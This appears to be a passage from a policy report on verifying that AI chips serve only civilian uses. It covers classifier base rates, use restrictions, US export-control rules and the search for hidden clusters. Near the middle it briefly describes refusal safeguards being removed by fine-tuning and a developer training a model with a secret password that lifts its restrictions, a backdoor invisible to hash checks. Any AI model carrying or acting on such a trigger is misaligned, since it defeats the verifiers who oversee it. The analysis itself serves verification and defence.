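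In *Part III*, the last of a series of reports on flexHEG devices, Aarne and Petrie (2025) discuss whether such a device could shut down a chip being used in a military drone. They expect that it would be hard for the chip to determine even that it was controlling a drone, let alone what the drone was dropping. They also imagine a drone run by a language model that can distinguish offense from defense and refuses to attack, but they count this among their most speculative ideas. A person standing next to the drone could see what it was carrying. Coordinates on a front line would also be evidence of the drone's purpose, but the verifier would then be relying on a map of the war rather than on anything in the model.

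Scher and Thiergart note that a model answering questions about sports produces very similar chip activity to the same model answering questions about cybersecurity. Power readings can't distinguish the two, but anyone who can read the requests in the usage logs can do so immediately. However, the topic of a request doesn't establish whether its use is civilian, since a hospital's security staff ask about cybersecurity and an army's fitness instructors may ask about sports.

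The difference between topic and purpose matters most in the search for software vulnerabilities. Suppose someone gives the model the code of a widely used file server and asks it to find a flaw and show that an attacker could use it. The company that maintains the server would ask this to repair the flaw, and an intelligence agency would ask it to break in, but both would get the same answer from the model.

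Keywords don't distinguish the maintainer's requests from the agency's. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) uses search patterns to sort security prompts by task, and its pattern for assessing vulnerabilities includes "exploit", "cve" (the prefix of the catalog numbers for publicly known flaws) and "metasploit" (a program for testing attacks). These words identify the task well, but defenders and attackers both need them. Later requests might help, since a maintainer would probably ask for a repair next, but the agency could also ask for a repair, or carry out the break-in with other tools.

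Logistics planning is just as ambiguous. A planner who has 30 trucks to deliver 400 pallets of water, fuel and medical supplies to six sites within 48 hours, while two bridges are closed, could be working for a flood relief agency or an infantry brigade. Johansson and Riihonen (2025), in *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, asked Microsoft's Copilot about possible military uses and then studied which of them someone could build with Microsoft's commercial cloud services. They concluded that the ability to summarize and generate text directly supports many military applications. Insurers and hospitals buy the same models to summarize and generate text.

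Defense companies add to this overlap by working directly with commercial model developers. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* lists partnerships between Anduril and OpenAI, Palantir and Microsoft, and Lockheed Martin and Meta.

### When evidence leaves the odds unchanged

These cases have the same structure, which Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, makes explicit. Let M mean that a piece of work is military, C that it is civilian, and E the evidence the verifier obtains. Then

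P(M given E) / P(C given E) = [ P(M) / P(C) ] × [ P(E given M) / P(E given C) ]

The left side is the odds that the work is military once the verifier has the evidence. The first ratio on the right is the odds beforehand. The second, called the likelihood ratio, is the probability of the evidence if the work is military divided by its probability if the work is civilian.

Suppose the verifier initially estimates that one request in 1,000 is military, which makes the odds 1 to 999. It then sees the request about the 30 trucks. If military and civilian planners are equally likely to send this exact text, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 1 to 999, no matter how secure the recording hardware is.

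Kimpson and colleagues apply the same reasoning to power readings. They describe a decoy program that performs every step of training, including the weight update, and then discards the result. Its power trace is statistically the same as real training's, so any detector must flag the two equally often. The argument also applies to judging purpose whenever military and civilian work produce the same files and requests.

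Arms inspectors in the past could often measure something with a likelihood ratio far from 1. The Soviet SS-20 and SS-25 missiles had an identical first stage, but the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned only the SS-20. According to Help Net Security, inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons they gave off. The Soviet Union could not easily hide this physical difference.

A narrow targeting model is more like the missiles. Such a model might take in infrared images from an aircraft, mark the armored vehicles and rank them as aim points. Its training set would contain hundreds of thousands of these images, labeled by tank type. If, for illustration, 60% of military targeting projects had data like this and only one in 10,000 civilian projects did, the likelihood ratio would be 0.6 / 0.0001 = 6,000. Prior odds of 1 to 999 would then become about 6 to 1 in favor of a military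 purpose, a probability of about 86%.

The model would also recognize tanks in infrared far better than a general model does, and its log would consist of aircraft images and aim points. The verifier should not give each of these findings the full weight of independent evidence, because both are expected from a model trained on such data. But the data, the model and the log all help distinguish military from civilian use here, and the developer can't remove the difference without making the model worse at its task.

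Most real requests give less evidence of military use than the targeting model but more than the trucks. Military users tend to use certain vocabulary and work on recurring kinds of problems, so they rarely make requests that civilians would be equally likely to make. A classifier can use these differences, but its usefulness depends on how rare military requests are.

### A classifier that is right 8% of the time

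Suppose the cluster answers a million requests a day, of which 0.1% are military. A classifier detects 90% of the military requests and wrongly flags 1% of the civilian ones. These assumed rates are fairly generous to the classifier, given how vague the category "military" is.

| Requests in a day | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Civilian | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
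| Total | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 10,890 flags, 900 are correct:

900 / 10,890 ≈ 8.3%

Bayes' rule gives the same answer. The likelihood ratio of a flag is 0.90 / 0.01 = 90, so a flag raises the odds from 1:999 to 90:999, or about 1:11. The flag is strong evidence, but the odds remain low because the verifier started from a low probability. For half the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.09%.

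If the multinational committee spent ten minutes on each flag, it would need about 1,815 hours of work a day, or 227 people working eight hours each. They would read 9,990 civilian requests daily, some containing patients' records. Even then, reading a request doesn't always show whether its purpose is civilian. A committee member who opens the message about the trucks sees the same text the classifier did, and may be no better at telling a relief agency from a brigade.

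Scher and Thiergart answer part of this problem well by arguing that a treaty classifier can miss many violations and still be useful, because a serious violator would need to send many requests and a single confirmed violation would have major consequences. Designers could set the classifier to flag only the most blatant cases. Suppose it detects 10% of military requests but wrongly flags only one civilian request in 100,000. It would produce about 110 flags a day, and 91% of them would be correct. If each military request had an independent 10% chance of detection, a planner who sent 50 would have a 0.9^50, or about 0.5%, chance of escaping detection.

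This works if the planner is careless, because a model that receives lists of air defense sites and aircraft loads every day would eventually trigger such a classifier. But the 50 chances are not independent if the planner avoids military terms in all 50 requests. The method also needs a category of request that civilians almost never send, which exists for targeting but not for logistics or vulnerability discovery.

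Grouping requests by customer has similar strengths. One flagged request in a hundred means little for an ordinary account, but 90 in a hundred would justify an inquiry. However, nearly every request from a company that tests hospitals' defenses against hackers would be flagged, and an air force office that words its requests carefully could avoid flags entirely.

### Barring data, users and outputs instead

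The best response to these problems is to use rules as a proxy for purpose. If a treaty bars particular data, users or outputs, the verifier only has to establish whether the rule was broken, without having to judge intentions. For example, a program can determine whether the training set contains missile telemetry. Evidence can have a very high likelihood ratio for a breach of such a rule even when its likelihood ratio for military purpose is close to 1.

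Scher gives an example of combining such rules. To prevent models from automating AI research, an agreement might allow no more than 5% of the training data to be computer code and require the finished model to score below a set limit on tests of AI research. Rules for civilian use could take the same form, and the cases above indicate what each would achieve.

| Rule | Would catch | Would miss |
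|---|---|---|
| No weapons telemetry or targeting images in training | Narrow targeting models | Staff work on a general model |
| A cap on the share of military text in training | A model trained mainly on military manuals | A small military data set within a large general one |
| No requests about cybersecurity | Open use of the model to find ways into foreign networks | The same work presented as ordinary debugging |
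| No military customers | An air force with an account in its own name | Contractors and intermediaries |
| No target lists or weapon commands as output | Direct use of the model in strikes | Supply plans, translations and summaries |
| Only listed single-purpose models | Staff work on a general model | A drone controller on the list |

The cap on military text offers limited protection when the training set is large. A 5% cap on a two-trillion-token training set would permit 100 billion tokens of military text, or 125 times the estimated size of EdgeRunner's data. To exclude a dataset the size of EdgeRunner's, the cap would have to be below 0.04%, and news reports and history books might then exceed it.

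Broad bans are easier to check than narrow ones. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a classifier could enforce a ban on everything related to cybersecurity more easily than a ban on offensive operations alone. But the broader ban would also exclude legitimate work. If 2% of the cluster's requests concerned security, it would block 20,000 a day, many of them from people protecting banks and hospitals. An intelligence agency could also try to evade the ban by submitting a piece of code as an ordinary programming problem and asking why it crashes.

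A possible compromise is to move ambiguous work to places with closer supervision. Aarne and Petrie suggest this for biology, where flexHEG devices could prevent ordinary civilian chips from training on certain kinds of dangerous data, so that such training would happen only in controlled facilities. States could similarly license a few sites for vulnerability research, where inspectors would examine which flaws researchers find and whether they report them for repair. The inspectors would then have evidence of what people did with the output, which a general service's logs usually lack. This arrangement would not work for logistics, which is too common to confine to a few sites.

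Some rules would require a safeguard instead of banning a use. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, a 2025 report on the same kind of device, proposes that chips produce receipts confirming that safeguards against particular uses, including military use, were in place while a model ran. A receipt, like the attested filter described earlier, would not show how much military work got past the safeguard.

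Developers could also train the model to refuse military requests. Ansari finds that further training can remove such safeguards, though a hash check would reveal the altered weights within the certified cluster. Scher and Thiergart describe a trick that a hash check would not detect. The developer could train the model from the start to drop its restrictions when a user enters a secret password, so the approved weights would already contain the backdoor.

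How far a set of rules supports the word "civilian" depends on how much military work its authors have left possible. Suppose the treaty bans only weapons data and targeting outputs, and that 95% of military requests and 99.9% of civilian ones comply. Learning that a request complies then multiplies the odds that it is military by

0.95 / 0.999 ≈ 0.95

so odds of 1 to 999 become about 1 to 1,050. The rule may have stopped the most dangerous uses, yet the verifier knows hardly more about the requests that remain. If the treaty also excluded military customers and cybersecurity, perhaps only 40% of military requests and 97% of civilian ones would comply. The factor would then be about 0.41 and the odds about 1 to 2,400, at the cost of refusing some 30,000 civilian requests a day.

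Much of that improvement would probably come from the ban on military customers, because the ban covers the trucks and the file server as well as the tanks. Enforcing it requires knowing who the customers are.

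## Location and customer checks in current export controls

Governments already require chip sellers to find out who their customers are, mainly through export controls. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides which advanced chips companies may sell abroad, to whom and on what conditions. Unlike a treaty between rivals, these controls are rules that one government sets for trade in its own technology. But they indicate how well a state can currently check three of the six claims in a civilian certificate: where the chips are, who uses them and for what purpose.

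### How signal delay limits a chip's distance

No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers a message quickly must be nearby. A location check combines this limit with the chip's signing key:

1. A trusted server at a known address sends the chip a fresh random number and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
3. The server stops the timer and checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate.
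4. The server calculates the greatest distance from which the reply could have come, signs the result and sends it to the verifier.

If T is the time for the round trip, s the shortest time in which the chip could produce a signature and v the speed of the signal, the distance d satisfies

d ≤ v × (T − s) / 2

Light travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond in optical fiber and 300 in a vacuum. Ignoring the signing time, a 4-millisecond round trip over fiber places the chip within 400 kilometers. An operator could use faster radio links, so a cautious verifier would assume the vacuum speed, which gives 600 kilometers.

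Suppose a server in Singapore receives a chip's reply in 4 milliseconds, and the operator says the chip is in Singapore too. Hong Kong is about 2,600 kilometers away, so a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds by fiber, or 17 by a perfect radio link. The 4-millisecond reply rules out Hong Kong and the rest of China, but the chip could still be in a warehouse across the strait in Malaysia, and the delay is too coarse to distinguish one building in Singapore from another.

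An operator can delay a reply but can't make it arrive sooner than the speed of light allows. Busy networks and indirect cable routes also cause delays, and each extra millisecond adds 100 kilometers to the maximum possible distance at fiber speed. The verifier can repeat the test and keep the shortest time, or use several servers and find the area within range of all of them. With well-placed servers, this is precise enough to confirm a country or region, but confirming a street address still requires someone to go there and read the serial numbers.

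The check locates the signing key, which is normally inside the chip. An owner who extracted the key could copy it to a computer in Singapore, and that computer could reply to the server in place of a chip in Shenzhen. Forwarding the server's messages to Shenzhen without copying the key would fail, because the replies would arrive too late.

### Nvidia, G42 and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia has begun to require location checks from some of its many neocloud customers, companies that specialize in renting out AI chips. On November 30, 2026, it announced that those based outside the United States must install its Fleet Intelligence software. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that the software is free and that Nvidia presents it as an anti-smuggling measure. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to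 Track GPU Locations* (2026), the software assesses location from server telemetry and communication delays.

The operator installs a read-only program on each server that sends telemetry to a cloud service run by Nvidia. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) adds that the program is open source and works with Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. It uses attestation only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin, so the evidence from Hopper chips, which include the H100 and H200, is weaker if the operator is willing to falsify readings.

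Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 GPUs, according to TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities*, enough for ten clusters the size of the one in the example. Neocloud operators are to use it to confirm the identity and location of their hardware during US government inspections, and Nvidia will make its own visits after delivery. But TechRadar notes that Nvidia has not disclosed its enforcement procedures or any penalties, and TecnoAndroid found no deadline and no description of how the location check would work during an audit. The number of GPUs shows how widely operators have installed the software, but not how often it would detect a relocated chip.

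In February 2026 G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi that has US approval to buy Nvidia's most powerful chips, announced that it intends to build an "assurance framework" for American chips in its data centers. According to Combs in *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work*, Jacob Helberg, the US undersecretary of state for economic affairs, told a congressional committee that the company would voluntarily use cryptographic tracking and verify its end users, and that American officials would be able to see whether anyone was using the clusters improperly. Helberg spoke of "total transparency", but G42 had announced only an intention to build the framework. Improper use here mainly means access by a barred party, not military work by an approved customer.

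The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would direct the Bureau of Industry and Security to require location tracking for exported advanced chips. Mondaq reports that by early October 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had passed it with broad bipartisan support and the Senate's annual defense bill included a companion version. The act would strengthen claims about where chips are, but not about who uses them.

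### The November 2026 rule on rented computing

For years, American export controls did not treat renting out computing power as an export. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took this position in 2009 and repeated it in 2014, according to The Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that couldn't buy advanced chips could therefore rent time on them in Malaysia or Singapore.

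The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), released on November 16, restricts this practice. It is an interim final rule, so it took effect on publication three days later, although the public can still comment. An exporter now needs a license if it knows that its chips will go to a data center that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies from Macau or from countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran.

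The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), a measure of a chip's capacity. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) gives the definition:

TPP = 2 × (peak multiply-accumulate rate) × (bit length)

A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. The rule counts each one as two operations, so a chip's TPP is twice the number it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers. An H100 can do about 989.5 trillion per second with 8-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of 2 × 989.5 × 8 = 15,832. With 16-bit numbers it is half as fast, so its TPP is the same, and regulators can use TPP to convert simply between number formats.

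A data center crosses the threshold when it provides 758 H100s (12 million divided by 15,832) or 334 of the newer B200s to covered companies. If the 10,000 chips in the example were H100s, the operator could rent about 7.5% of them to covered companies without reaching the limit. Splitting the chips among several sites doesn't avoid the limit if the sites work as a single pool, because the rule adds their capacity together.

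TPP measures chips' potential performance, not their actual use. At the rates assumed earlier, 758 H100s would perform about 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days, nearly as much as was used to train Google's PaLM. The threshold therefore limits the training of large models. But in under six minutes, 757 of the same chips could perform the estimated 10^20 FLOP needed to adapt a model to military documents.

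The headquarters test covers a company if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in one of the listed countries, so a Singapore subsidiary of a Shanghai company counts as Chinese. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* describes earlier guidance that applied the same test to chip sales to Chinese companies' units abroad. The test covers both a hospital group in Shanghai and an arms manufacturer in Beijing, although the bureau can consider the difference between them when it reviews each license application.

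An exporter selling to a data center must obtain information about how the data center checks its own customers, including whether anyone in a listed country directly or indirectly owns or controls those customers. If the data center refuses or can't provide enough information, the bureau presumes that the exporter knows of a prohibited use, unless the exporter resolves the doubt before the sale. This is a sensible way to allocate the burden of proof, because a data center can't escape the rule by keeping poor records.

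The duty also applies when a customer from an unlisted country trains models for a Chinese company or provides models to one, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Under the bureau's interpretation of an older rule, exporters already needed a license if a covered company was the buyer or used more than half of a data center's computing power remotely.

If a data center starts serving covered companies above the threshold after the sale, its operator needs authorization even if it played no part in the original purchase, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Operators that already provided such services had 90 days to obtain a license. National Law Review notes that the rule doesn't cover chips installed in the United States, because they haven't been exported. Restricting a Chinese company that rents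 those chips would require other controls.

WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether the bureau has the legal power to impose all of these requirements. The bureau previously supported a bill to extend its authority to remote access, but Congress has not passed it. If a court struck down the remote-access parts of the rule, much of the evidence about remote users would again depend on what companies chose to disclose.

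### How could anyone check the recommender exemption?

The rule exempts data centers that provide computing power to covered companies only for commercial recommender systems, such as the programs that choose which products an online store displays. The Bureau of Industry and Security explains that these systems don't pose the same threat to national security. This is a narrow civilian-use rule, because the same chips, rented in the same data center by the same Chinese retailer, are exempt for one use and restricted for another.

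The exemption for recommender systems covers only those designed and used exclusively to rank, filter or suggest commercial products, services or content, based on factors such as users' behavior and past purchases. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that a system that generates new text, images, software or other content doesn't qualify. To claim the exemption, the supplier sends the Bureau of Industry and Security a report that includes the customer's name, the TPP provided and the checks it made. Katten also found that the document's introduction suggests operators serving recommender systems will need a license after 90 days, while the rule itself exempts them. The bureau's website, *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls*, now links to reporting instructions for exclusions under the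 rule.

A report of this kind is paper evidence, but it could be backed by stronger technical evidence than most claims about purpose. A recommender's output is easy to recognize. Suppose a store's recommender picks 20 products from a catalog of ten million and returns their catalog numbers. The operator could attest that it is running a program that can output only catalog numbers. An inspector could then look up a random sample of those numbers on the store's public website, without learning who the shoppers were.

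The program could still rank things other than products. An intelligence agency could replace the shoppers with analysts and the products with suspects and run much the same calculation. If the program could use only the public catalog, checking the catalog would expose this. An operator might also use catalog numbers as a code, since twenty choices from ten million products can carry about 58 bytes, enough for a short sentence. The verifier could expose this by re-running a sample of requests, because the approved program would return different products.

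Exclusive use is harder to check. Suppose the retailer rents 2,000 H100s to handle its busiest hours, and they sit idle for six hours a night. That leaves 12,000 chip-hours a day, while adapting a model to military documents would take an estimated 70. The verifier would therefore have to account for the idle time as well as the recommendations. Detecting training would help little, since retailers also train their recommenders, often on new data every day. Frequent training also changes the weights and their hash, so the verifier would need to approve the training program and check its records instead of approving one fixed model.

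These problems look solvable for recommenders because they remain useful when their inputs and outputs are restricted. A chatbot that could answer only with numbers from a product catalog would lose most of its customers, so the exemption's method doesn't extend easily to the general-purpose models that dominate the example cluster.

### What exporters certify when they sell H200s to China

American rules on direct sales to China address military use more explicitly. Since January 15, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security has reviewed applications to sell the H200 and comparable chips to China case by case, where previously it presumed that it would refuse them. The bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) limits this route to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Applicants must also provide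 several certifications, with different kinds of evidence.

| What the applicant certifies | Evidence behind it |
|---|---|
| The chips are no more powerful than the application states | An independent US laboratory tests a sample from the batch |
| Sales to China and Macau stay within half of US sales, measured in TPP | Shipping figures |
| The chips are not for military or military-intelligence users or uses, or for nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons | The applicant's confirmation |
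| Barred parties will not get remote access | A description of the buyer's customer checks, and a list of intended remote users in or from China, Macau and six other countries |
| A buyer that rents out the chips will not pass models to barred parties | The applicant's inquiry, through the buyer if necessary |
| The site is secure | A description of its physical security |

The only technical test is of the chips themselves. Before they leave the United States, a laboratory measures their processing performance, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and the speed of their links to other chips. The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States and have no financial stake in the sale. The test gives good evidence that a chip sold as an H200 is one, but it takes place before the buyer has run anything on the chip.

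The assurance that there will be no military use relies on written certification. The bureau says it will routinely confirm relevant parts of the certifications by any methods it considers appropriate, so it could inspect sites or ask for technical records. But the text doesn't require signed reports from the chips, usage logs or training records. The bureau expected about 100 more applications a year and estimated that the changes would add 28.3 hours of paperwork in total, or about 17 minutes per application.

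Paper certification can still deter violations, because an exporter that signs a false statement risks penalties, and a buyer with a large commercial business may not want to lose its supply of chips. It works best on parties within reach of American law. It has less effect on a military research institute that signed nothing and gets access through a company that did.

Some of the conditions concern models, which are much easier to move than chips. A buyer that rents out computing power needs the bureau's authorization to transfer weights trained on the chips to any user not disclosed in the license application. On a plain reading, publishing the weights would break this condition, since anyone could download them. The bureau could easily see that weights had been published, but it would also have to show that they were trained on the licensed chips, which would require a training record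 of the kind described earlier. The buyer must also refuse barred parties remote access, even indirectly, to any algorithm trained on the chips. For a public chatbot, that would mean identifying barred users even when their sign-up details don't reveal who they are, such as an army officer who registers with a private telephone number.

The sales have drawn criticism because of who the buyers are. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, told Combs that the companies had ties to Chinese security services. A customer check would need to establish what those ties are, since a company can have a security ministry as a client and still do most of its work for shoppers.

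### Who the customer is and what the work is for

Customer identity is a good proxy for purpose when the customer does only one kind of work and uses its own name. If a missile design bureau rents 500 chips, the verifier can reasonably refuse it without reading its prompts. Identity can also show the purpose of a request when the content doesn't, as with a plan for 30 trucks that could come from a relief agency or an infantry brigade.

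Customer checks cost much less than installing thousands of probes, and cloud companies already collect names, payment details and contracts. The checks also work better for large users than for small ones. Someone who rents thousands of chips for months has to pay a large bill, negotiate a contract and usually talk to engineers, which leaves many records for an investigator to compare.

Shell companies can hide the customer behind a chain of owners. Suppose a covered company sets up five of them in different countries, and each rents 200 H100s from the same data center. Together they use 15.8 million TPP, well above the American threshold. If investigators trace four of the five to the parent, the known total is 12.7 million, which is still above the threshold. If they trace only three, the total falls to 9.5 million and the arrangement appears to need no license under the new rule. The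 rule directs data centers to look for indirect ownership and control, but the totals will be reliable only if the company registers are accurate.

Resale can also hide the final users from a data center. The data center may know that it rents 1,000 chips to a broker, but not that the broker rents them to a software company that sells answers to the final users. Katten warns data centers about opaque resellers and recommends contracts that restrict resale and let the operator audit customers and suspend service. Such a contract helps when the broker is honest or fears an audit. For stronger evidence, a verifier could require every final user to sign requests with a personal key, which would tie each request to a registered account but would not show who typed it or who had asked for the work.

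Customer checks cannot rule out military use when a civilian company also has military contracts, even if every name is correct. For example, a logistics company might plan deliveries for both supermarkets and an army. Its registration, owners and payments would be genuine, and its staff would use the same model for both clients. The verifier could require a separate account for the army's work, but an employee could enter the army's deliveries under the supermarket account and describe the depots as stores.

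Excluding every company that has a military contract would close this gap, but it would also exclude major civilian providers. Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI all have partnerships with defense companies, and together they serve a large share of the civilian demand that a certificate is supposed to protect. A limit on the share of revenue from military clients would keep such companies eligible, but revenue is a poor measure of computing use. A contract that brings in 2% of a company's income could use 20% of its chips, or a few chips for something far more dangerous than the rest of its business.

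Export controls also have the advantage of local cooperation, which a treaty between rivals would lack. When the United States checks a neocloud in Malaysia, the neocloud usually has commercial reasons to cooperate, and its government may help. In the example, the state that owns the 10,000-chip cluster also registers companies, licenses hospitals and issues identity cards. It could use genuine documents to set up a civilian customer as a front for its air force, and that customer would pass every check. The verifier would then need evidence that the state doesn't produce itself, such as foreign bank records, interviews with staff or visits to the hospitals that supposedly use the chips.

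## Military computing outside the certified sites

Suppose the rival has checked the bank records, interviewed the staff and visited the hospitals, and has correctly concluded that the 10,000 chips serve civilian customers. The air force could still plan its strikes on undeclared chips, at a military data center that the treaty doesn't cover, or on a single server with a copy of the hospitals' model. The certificate would be true, but the rival would learn very little from it about the state's military AI.

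Baker and colleagues point out that a cheating state will choose the route with the lowest risk of detection, so a verification system is about as strong as its weakest part. If a verifier would catch 99% of violations at declared sites but only 20% of hidden clusters, the state would build a hidden cluster and face a 20% risk of detection.

### How large a hidden cluster could be

A verifier can search for undeclared computing by following the chips or by looking for the buildings. *How to Catch a GPU* predicts that tracking new chips will work because so few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the advanced logic chips, three firms make the fast memory, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to its data center and enter it in a registry.

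Chips that companies have already sold are harder to find. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose a census based on manufacturers' records, with random visits to check that registered owners still have their chips. They expect good coverage because a fairly small number of multinational companies hold most of the chips. But they doubt that anyone could prove that a government has no secret data center, partly because the government can press companies under its jurisdiction to falsify their records.

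According to *How to Catch a GPU*, the research organization Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributes 1.12 million of the rest to China, and the other 3.36 million belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Investigators could probably trace many of these too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for, an approximate upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. The figure for China is especially uncertain, and ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes its title question as still unanswered.

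A million chips, a hundred times as many as in the example cluster, would reach 10^26 FLOP in about three days at the rates assumed earlier. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, so a million would need about 1.3 gigawatts. That would be very hard to hide in one place, so several smaller clusters are more plausible.

Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI has identified the facilities that house only about three million of the 20.2 million chips, or 15%. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists satellite images, permits and company statements as its most useful sources, but a secret site would offer only satellite images. In 404 Media's *Researchers are hunting America for hidden datacenters*, Epoch AI warns that many sites below 100 megawatts could together provide significant computing power. By Scher and Thiergart's figure, one such site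 could hold up to 77,000 H100s.

The table shows how the visible signs disappear as a cluster shrinks. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100.

| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | What an observer might notice |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 130–200 megawatts | A large power supply, construction work and a big cooling plant |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers beside an unusually small building |
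| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatt | Almost nothing, since everything fits in a 12-meter container |

A cluster of 10,000 chips fits in a building of about 2,000 square meters. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, so a row of cooling towers beside such a small building looks odd. In a test by the researcher Joshua Clymer, software examining satellite images recognized every data center above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. *How to Catch a GPU* takes its 10-megawatt detection limit from this one test and acknowledges that intelligence agencies may do better.

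Electricity records could help, but they usually require the cooperation of the power company, and the state under suspicion may control it. The state could also generate its own power. Scher and Thiergart note that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to a few hundred megawatts, which is enough for 100,000 H100s. They also report that chips' performance per watt is rising about 1.6-fold a year. If that continued for five years, the same computing power would need only

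130 / 1.6^5 ≈ 12 megawatts

which is close to the limit in Clymer's test.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) considers infrared imaging particularly promising for finding concealed data centers, because the chips give off so much heat. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, examined a case in which it would probably fail. They imagined 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed, in 75 to 100 pods about 35 meters down. The current carries the heat away and warms by

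ΔT = P / (c × v × w × h)

where P is the heat output, c the heat needed to warm a cubic meter of seawater by one degree, v the speed of the current, w the width of the cluster and h the depth of the layer that mixes. For 200 megawatts, a width of 100 meters and a mixing depth of 10 meters, a current of only 0.17 meters a second keeps the warming to 0.3°C. That is within the sea's natural variation, and coastal currents are usually faster. Underwater microphones could pick up the hum of the transformers, but probably only from 5 to 20 kilometers away, and ships and wind farms hum at the same frequency.

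The builders would be more likely to give the site away. Perhaps 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the power cable it would need, and monitors can track them. Repairs would be a bigger problem. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a run on 100,000 would stop every half hour. Some repairs require a technician to unplug or clean a connector. Teague and colleagues conclude that a state would find it easier to hide a cluster underground or in an ordinary industrial building, where deliveries and technicians attract little attention.

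Human sources can reveal military computing at a site whatever the size of its cooling plant. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* suggests that governments encourage whistleblowers and search customs data for shipments of key components. Aarne and Petrie expect intelligence agencies to watch for AI researchers whose behavior suddenly changes and for companies that look like fronts. Baker and colleagues regard whistleblowing, interviews and intelligence as three separate ways to catch a violation, but the first two depend on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. If each insider independently had a 1% chance of talking in a given year, the chance of a leak that year would be 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%, for a staff of 200 and about 10% for a staff of ten. A state would also choose such a small staff carefully, which would probably lower the risk further.

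A government could hide a cluster inside a declared data center. Baker lists ways to do this, such as mixing unreported chips with the reported ones, putting them in a secret room or moving them during an inspection. A government could also claim that chips had gone missing and send them to a secret site. Aarne and Petrie note that this excuse works only if some chips really do disappear. If a state had two million registered chips and lost 1% of them a year, those 20,000 chips would be enough for two clusters like the one in the example.

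*Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considers an evader who divides thousands of GPUs into small groups, each below the size that an owner must report. To stop such groups from training a dangerous model together, the institute's proposed treaty sets a limit of 25 gigabits a second on network links, which is slower than the connections inside AI clusters but faster than almost any home internet connection. The limit would do little to prevent inference, because each group could answer requests without the others.

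*How to Catch a GPU* concludes that nobody could fully rule out a hidden facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if a state worked hard to conceal it, although a facility at the upper end of that range would be difficult to hide. The rival could therefore verify every chip in the example cluster and still not rule out a secret one of the same size.

### What to do about known military sites

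Armed forces will also have data centers that their rivals know about. A treaty could leave these sites out, limit their size, or require a few narrow statements about what happens inside.

Leaving military sites out is the easiest option to negotiate, but the state could then get a certificate without giving up any military computing. Suppose it has two sites with 10,000 chips each, and each site uses half its chips for civilian work and half for military work. If the state moves all the civilian work to one site and all the military work to the other, the first site qualifies for a truthful civilian certificate, and the armed forces still have 10,000 chips.

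A cap would prevent the military site from growing. Aarne and Petrie discuss caps on a state's total data center computing, which inspectors could check by tracking the chip supply without monitoring what the chips do. The same method could apply to military sites alone. With a cap of 2,000 chips, a military site would need about four years to reach 10^26 FLOP at the rates assumed earlier, so it could hardly keep up with frontier training. But the same chips could form 250 servers of eight chips each, which is plenty for planning and analysis. The military may also want to keep the location of its computers secret from inspectors. Harack and colleagues recommend research on data centers built into containers, which a verifier could monitor even after the armed forces moved them to undisclosed locations.

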